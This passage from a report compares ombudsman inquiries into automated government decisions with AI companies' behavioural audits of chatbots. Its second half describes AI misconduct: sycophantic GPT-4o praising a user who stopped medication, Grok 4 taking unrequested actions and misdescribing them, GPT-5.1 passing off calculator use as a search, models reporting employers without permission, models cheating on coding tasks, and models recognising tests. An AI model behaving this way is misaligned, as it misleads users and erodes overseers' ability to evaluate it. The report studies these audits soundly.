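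The employment department accepted every recommendation, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). In December a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies were fixing the problems and how well they oversaw the private firms whose decisions affect jobseekers. The department has since planned compensation. It will not reduce or cancel payments again until it can show that the process is lawful, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

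This is a much better outcome than in 2017, but the department, not the investigation, discovered the fault. The 964 cancellations had ended four months before the department told the ombudsman. The office independently established that the cancellations were unlawful and looked for the cause.

A random sample of all benefit decisions might well have missed the fault. If the agencies had made a million decisions in that period, 300 random files would have had only a 25% chance of including one of the 964. Every cancellation of this kind broke the same rule, so an investigator who listed the types of decision the software made, and compared one or two of each with the current law, would very probably have noticed the fault. This would also have been far less work than a large sample.

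### Finland's automated tax decisions

The Finnish case began when taxpayers complained that their tax decisions were wrong. Hirvonen (2022), a legal researcher, recounts that the deputy ombudsman asked the Tax Administration for an explanation in 2018 and learned that software had handled the process from start to finish. The inquiry then moved from the individual errors to whether any law authorised the procedure, who was accountable for a decision that no official had made, and whether taxpayers could understand what had happened.

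On 20 November 2019, Maija Sakslin, the Finnish deputy ombudsman responsible for taxation, found that the procedure lacked an appropriate and precise basis in law. She also called on the government to examine without delay whether the rest of the public administration needed rules. In a later submission to the government, she called it regrettable that the Tax Administration had adopted automation widely without a proper legal assessment (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, the Finnish ombudsman's office, 2022).

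The government drafted a general law on automated decisions and a separate one for tax and customs, and asked Sakslin to comment on both in 2022. The Tax Administration may now decide tax matters partly or wholly by automation, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page from YTJ, Finland's business information service.

A few complaints were enough for Sakslin to raise the legal question because it was the same for every taxpayer, so she did not need to know how many tax decisions were wrong. But a finding about legal authority does not show how often the software taxed people too much, and a law that authorises automated decisions does not make them correct. Robodebt could have benefited from both a legal analysis of averaging and a sample to measure its effects.

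### Emptied bank accounts in New South Wales

Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines and other debts in the Australian state of New South Wales. It can send a bank a garnishee order, which requires the bank to take money from the debtor's account. As it automated the process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to The New Daily (2021).

People complained to the state's ombudsman after finding their accounts empty. "These people were not complaining to us about the use of automation," the ombudsman, Paul Miller, told Information Age. They could describe the harm exactly but did not know about the automation, so investigators had to find out that the same software had been used in many of the cases.

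In 2019 Revenue NSW changed the process to include a human official. This made the system fairer, but the NSW Ombudsman still doubted that it was lawful and obtained independent legal advice. In November 2021 the office published a case study of the system, *Annexure A* (2021), with a report to the state parliament, *The new machinery of government* (2021), on how the law applies to automated decisions throughout the public sector.

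The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (April 2024) formally found that the process had been unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. Involving a human official did not solve the problem, because for the next three years the system did not give decision-makers complete information. The report called this conduct "wrong", and the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all its recommendations.

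An office that looked only at the complaints might have closed the matter in 2019, when the agency agreed to involve a person. It would have had to check what that person could see to know whether they were making a decision or just approving the software's. The complaint-led inquiry went deeper than the own-motion investigation of Robodebt because the office kept returning to the legal question, but the formal finding came more than eight years after the unlawful period began.

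The office also ran a research project on automation in government, which the NSW Ombudsman later described to a parliamentary committee. Such research can identify uses of automation that complaints would miss, because people who do not know that software decided their case cannot report it to an ombudsman.

### Families in the Netherlands

The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report on childcare benefit is a looser comparison, because it examined a decision about a group of people rather than a particular piece of software. In September 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefit of about 232 families who all used the same childminding agency. The report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), found that the authority had treated the families with disproportionate harshness.

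The fault resembles the one in Robodebt. The authority withdrew money because of a general suspicion and left each family to show it was entitled. The government later accepted that officials should have established whether a family was entitled to the benefit before stopping it, according to a written answer by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority.

Acceptance did not bring a prompt remedy. The Nextens news service reported that the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, had to ask the responsible minister again for a solution for 235 families after the Council of State, a high court, ruled in one family's case. That family had been unable to pay for childcare after suddenly losing the benefit, and the authority had then demanded money back because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a Dutch member of parliament described parents who faced demands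 for tens of thousands of euros while their objections went unanswered.

The investigation was thorough, but it covered only the clients of a single agency, so it could not show whether officials were treating other families in the same way. The scandal eventually proved to involve tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Looking in 2017 at families who used other agencies might have revealed the scale of the problem sooner.

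### How early each lead worked

The cases differ in what alerted the ombudsman and in how long the fault had lasted by the time the office published a finding.

| Case | What alerted the office | From the start of the fault to the finding | What the finding left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Complaints and press criticism | 1 year 9 months | Whether averaging was lawful, and how many debts were wrong |
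| Jobseekers' payments | The department's own disclosure and a welfare council's complaint | 3 years 4 months | Little about legality, but the cancellations had already ended |
| Finnish tax decisions | Taxpayers' complaints | Start of the fault unclear; one to two years after the office's first questions | How often the software was wrong |
| New South Wales bank accounts | Debtors' complaints | 8 years 3 months | Little about this system, but it took years to settle the law |
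| Dutch childcare benefit | The treatment of one group of families | 2 years 11 months | Whether other families had suffered the same |

The fastest investigation, into Robodebt, had the worst result. The scheme was already a public controversy, and the office planned a preliminary report within three or four weeks. Speed mattered because the department was sending out thousands of demands, but the office could have published a short interim report saying that the legal question was open and that nobody had checked a sample of the debts.

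What prompted an investigation seems to have mattered less than the questions the investigators asked. Complaints led the Finnish and New South Wales offices to faults in the law that no complainant had described, while Australia's national office was free to choose its subject but stayed close to what people were complaining about. In all three cases, complaints showed that people were being harmed but not why.

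Someone had raised concerns before each of the five inquiries, so they cannot show what an ombudsman would find by inspecting automated systems that nobody had criticised. The jobseekers' case suggests that such inspections could be worthwhile. The people affected by a fault that begins when a law changes cannot see it, but anyone with a list of the software's decisions can easily find it by comparing them with the new law. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. These purposes do not include lawfulness, the question on which the 2017 investigation failed.

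## Finding recurring flaws in AI models: user reports and self-started review

The government software behind Robodebt followed fixed rules, so an investigator could find the fault by finding the wrong rule. Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate each answer from patterns learned in training and may answer the same question in several ways. Their developers often want them to weigh each situation instead of applying a rule. An investigator therefore has no faulty rule to look for. A flawed model is more like a benefits office whose staff are all slightly too harsh, so that each refusal is defensible but there are too many of them.

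Suppose thousands of people describe a quarrel with their partner to a chatbot and ask who was wrong. Sympathy is a reasonable response to any one of them. But if the chatbot tells nearly all of them that they were right, it is probably flattering people, because some of them must have been wrong. No user can see this, since each reads only their own answer.

AI companies learn about recurring faults in their models from user reports or by looking for them. A behavioural audit is a planned test or review of many outputs to find these faults before a user reports them. It resembles an ombudsman's own-initiative investigation, except that the company that made the model usually carries it out.

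### How little one user can see

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured some of these leanings. *Claude's values across models and languages* compares three models in the 20 languages people most often use with them. It draws on 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, about 5,000 for each model in each language. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each answer expressed. The researchers condensed these labels into four scales, one of which runs from deference to the user to caution about risks. They adjusted for differences in what users asked and in the values users expressed.

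On that scale, the average answer from Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and the average answer from Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. This gap of 0.38 standard deviations is small compared with how much individual conversations vary. If the conversations follow a bell curve, a random one with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61% of the time. By Lehr's rule, an investigator would need about 110 conversations with each model to detect the difference reliably.

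Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality, though neither would have grounds for complaint. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the difference is a fault, because conversational norms also vary between languages. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so they may miss other leanings.

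### What users report

ChatGPT and Claude both let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On Claude's website, a rating also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Users can write to the company or post on social media too. Incident reports, which the company often has to write, are more formal. They describe serious events, such as an injury or a cyberattack that a model contributed to, and go to an authority or a public database.

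A company learns less from a rating than an ombudsman learns from a complaint. A claimant whose medical certificate went missing can explain that she posted it, but a user can give a thumbs-down without a reason. Companies can also train models on ratings. In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. If ratings are one of the signals, users who liked a flawed answer help make the model more likely to repeat the flaw.

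This risk is real for faults that users enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming a baseless suspicion that relatives were spying on them. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

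The pattern changed when people noticed the harm. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and some of them wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Ratings were above average where users had come to hold false beliefs, and most of these users kept those beliefs. Like the lottery customers who never knew that their tickets had won, they did not know they had anything to complain about. This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

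Companies also train preference models to predict which answers people would prefer, and use them to score new answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let the preference model choose. Giving it more answers to choose from hardly changed how often it picked a harmful one. The preference model did not correct the fault, though it did not reward it as strongly as raw ratings might have.

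Ratings are also a poor guide to trends. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the change was in Claude, its users, or only the kind of person who leaves a rating. Ontario's ombudsman had a similar problem interpreting the record number of complaints about jails.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

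In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with a fault that its tests had missed and users noticed within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

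OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had run the new version through its standard test questions and safety checks, given it to expert testers, and tried it on a small number of users. It did well on the test questions, and the users liked it. The safety checks mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

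Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to this vague unease and released the model. A week later it called this "the wrong call".

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. That day someone complained on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Many more users posted examples over the weekend. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic encouragement. Another user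 reported that ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking their medication, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, the unlawful emptying of bank accounts in New South Wales lasted more than three years.

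Users complained publicly early on and described the fault exactly, but their complaints may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI said its staff spent the weekend watching how people used the update and studying internal signals, which included user feedback. Milder flattery may also have predated the update, since the complaint on X used the word "lately" and Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates.

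Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Nolan, guessed that the trial had gone so well because users usually prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, even though they come to hate flattery when they meet it everywhere. If she is right, a trial that collected many single preferences could not have revealed the fault. People who used ChatGPT every day could notice it, and they could see on social media that it was happening to others too.

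Complaints worked here because the change was sudden and irritating, and users remembered how the model had behaved the week before. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery over ten small updates, fewer people would have had reason to object. The people who posted examples had also recognised the flattery, whereas someone who sincerely believed they were a prophet, and was glad to hear it confirmed, would have been unlikely to complain.

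OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to announce even subtle changes. An ombudsman might have recommended similar reforms, and would also have asked for a progress report six months later.

### Reading conversations in bulk

A company can also look for faults in what its model has already written. This is difficult because the conversations are private and users send millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, in which AI models summarise and group conversations so that researchers see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

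*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an early use of this approach, identified 3,307 values in the answers that Claude's models gave across about 700,000 conversations. It also found that Claude strongly resisted what users wanted in about 3% of cases. The list does not reveal a fault by itself, because nobody can say how often each value ought to appear. Comparing models and languages on four scales, as Anthropic did in 2026, is more useful because an unexplained difference is a reason to investigate.

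Anthropic has also used the method to measure sycophancy, a known fault. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026. The researchers kept about 639,000 so that no user counted twice, and selected about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A Claude model graded the answers for sycophancy, such as excessive praise or abandoning a sound opinion when the user objected. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

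Anthropic could not have obtained these figures from ratings alone, and they also helped it decide where to start. Relationships made up only 12% of the conversations but, by a rough calculation, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users disputed its answers.

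Anthropic invented relationship problems that put the same pressure on the model and used them in training. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, which users had submitted through the feedback button. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic could not tell how much the new training had contributed. The study combined its two kinds of evidence well, using the random sample to find where the fault was common and the users' submissions as hard cases for testing the remedy.

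Because AI graders work quickly, samples can be large enough to find rare faults. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. An ombudsman who read 300 files would miss a fault this rare about four times in five. Yet even at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with the fault.

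### Forecasting faults before release

The studies above examined models already in use, whereas OpenAI now also looks for faults in models it has not released. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. AI graders count the faults in the new answers. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to check its forecast.

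OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the frequency of 20 faults, including lying about the use of tools and producing sexual content that its rules forbid. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the new method predicted the direction in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the new method did no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as before, partly because many rates hardly changed.

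A company cannot rely on users to report every fault. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search, and a user who received the right number would have had little reason to suspect anything. OpenAI later found that its new method would have exposed this before the release. But the method predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

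OpenAI's sample is random, which ombudsmen's samples rarely are, but it leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The method also cannot reliably measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, such a fault could still occur up to 500 times daily. To find faults that are both rare and dangerous, companies need to create situations that are likely to trigger them.

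### Testing models in invented situations

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for behavioural audits. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee of a fictional company asking the model to summarise documents that contain evidence of fraud. An AI auditor invents the documents and tools and talks to the model under test as the user. Another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation for faults such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the worst examples. Testing an idea takes only a few minutes of a researcher's time.

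The initial trial tested 14 models in 111 situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version, published in January, with 181 situations. Two different auditors ran each situation and three judges scored every conversation, giving each model 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored best overall. xAI's Grok 4 misled users more than the other models. It tended to take actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribe them when the user asked.

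The scores allow comparisons between models but do not show how often users would encounter a fault, because they depend on how many of the situations could provoke it. Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. The Northern Ireland ombudsman's sample of disputed claims had the same limitation.

Anthropic now uses Petri when assessing each new Claude model. Newer models have often scored better, though not always. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended. When it released the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5. Publishing such results gives outsiders information that they could not easily have obtained from users.

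### Running the same case again

Recurring faults are easier to investigate and correct in an AI model than in a public body. The same model serves everybody, so a fault in it recurs wherever similar conversations occur. Nick Bennett examined three Welsh councils and could not be sure about the other 19, but an auditor who tests one copy of a model has tested every copy of that version. A remedy can also reach everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew its update from hundreds of millions of people in about a day, whereas an ombudsman would have to persuade 22 councils to make a change across Wales.

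An auditor can also rerun the same case with a model, changing one detail at a time. Anthropic did this after noticing during the Petri trial that models sometimes tried to report an employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Its researchers removed the managers' involvement in the wrongdoing, removed the instructions that gave the model freedom to act, or made the wrongdoing harmless. Each change affected how often the models tried to report, and removing the freedom to act generally had the largest effect. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets, which suggests that the familiar storyline influenced them more than the harm did.

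An ombudsman can rarely do anything similar. In Margaret Kelly's most telling disability case, officials happened to judge nearly identical evidence twice and reached opposite conclusions. Normally one official judges a claim once, and the ombudsman has to compare it with other claims that differ in many ways. Detecting unequal refusals required a sample of 1,400 files, partly because chance affects which cases end up in each group. With an AI model, an auditor could submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or language, and any consistent difference in the answers would come from that change. The auditor would still need to repeat each version several times, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

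A company may change its model during an audit, so a finding about the model can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the update it withdrew. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of some faults varied as much over the life of one model as between successive models, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions.

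### Audits that models can recognise

An audit in an invented situation is informative only if the model behaves as it would with real users, and models are increasingly good at telling tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of the two and asked which were which. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. In one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in about 27% of cases, but it almost never did so with real users. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave better, but an auditor cannot assume that its behaviour is typical.

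Anthropic has tried to make Petri's situations more realistic by rewriting them and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the share of tests in which Claude models remarked that they were being tested, typically by 47%. The changes also led some models to stop taking up the opportunities for misconduct that the auditor had planted, apparently because the models no longer noticed them among the routine material. If a more realistic test finds fewer faults, it may therefore only have become less effective.

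Giving the auditor instructions, tools and code from real products also helps make tests realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that this raised their average score for how often test conversations pass for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic tests.

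Ombudsmen know this problem from inspections, which is why Swedish inspectors visited some prisons unannounced. They avoid it when they read files that officials completed before anyone knew of an investigation. Analysing real conversations has the same advantage, because the conversations ended before researchers studied them. OpenAI's simulated conversations nearly match this, because everything except the last answer is real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

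### Who grades the answers

All of these methods use AI models to judge the answers, and the graders may share the faults they are meant to detect, because companies train their models on similar text and in similar ways. A grader that has learned to rate warm agreement as helpful may not mark excessive agreement as a fault. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, one Claude model graded the answers of others, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade models in the GPT-5 series.

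Using judges from different companies, as Petri 2.0 does with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, should reduce errors peculiar to one company. It does not help with errors that all three share, so the judges may agree and still be wrong. The same can happen when human reviewers share the outlook of the people they review. Staff at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found very few errors in its decisions, but a court later sent many of the same decisions back.

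Human checks of the graders have been limited so far. Sharma and colleagues reported that over 95% of their grader's ratings were within one level of a person's rating on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The grader could therefore rate a conversation mild when a person rated it moderate and still count as agreeing. Their preliminary filter also discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the sycophancy grades by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

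An audit team could improve on this by planting answers with known faults among the rest and counting how many the graders catch, as an ombudsman could do with files. This would work only for faults the team has already thought of. In April 2025, the people who came closest to noticing the flattery before the release were testers who talked to the model and found it slightly odd, but they could not have written a test for what bothered them.

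### Who chooses the subject

An ombudsman chooses what to examine in somebody else's organisation, whereas an AI company that audits its own model chooses the subject, defines the fault, holds the evidence and decides whether to publish. Anthropic reasonably chose to study relationships, which had more sycophantic conversations than any other subject. But a larger share of conversations about spirituality were sycophantic, and nobody outside the company could have required it to study those instead. Some of the guidance conversations may also have contained faults that Anthropic did not think to look for.

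Companies have reason to look hard for faults in their models, since a model that annoys users loses customers. They have less reason when users enjoy the fault, because correcting it could lose them money. Many users, for example, seem to enjoy being told they are right. The Australian department that ran Robodebt had a similar conflict of interest, and never estimated how many of the debts it issued were wrong.

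In May 2026 Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The UK government's AI Security Institute had already used the tool to study whether models would sabotage AI research. An independent auditor can now run the same tests on any company's public models, but would not have access to users' conversations with them. An ombudsman could demand the files, as Bennett did when Carmarthenshire's council had not answered a charity's questions.

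Outsiders who can't see a company's private conversations can partly make up for this with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether published conversations can replace private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have more of a given fault. That is accurate enough for an outsider to challenge a company's claim that a fault has nearly disappeared, but not to settle a dispute over a small difference.

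### What the law requires

Laws in the United States so far oblige AI companies mainly to report serious incidents. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report one. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This system relies on companies to report their own failures, although California's law also lets members of the public report incidents. But that law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that flattered millions of people would not normally qualify.

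Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit takes place whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, they could approve a model with a serious bias that the plan doesn't cover.

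The European Commission has the power that most resembles an ombudsman's own-initiative investigation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Ombudsmen can only make recommendations. Like the Welsh ombudsman, the Commission has to meet a test before it starts. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate a model to check that the provider is obeying the law, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whereas an ombudsman calls a failure systemic if it recurs across many cases. A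 model that was slightly too ready to agree with its users would easily meet the ombudsman's definition, but the Commission might have to show harm on a European scale before it could investigate on that ground.
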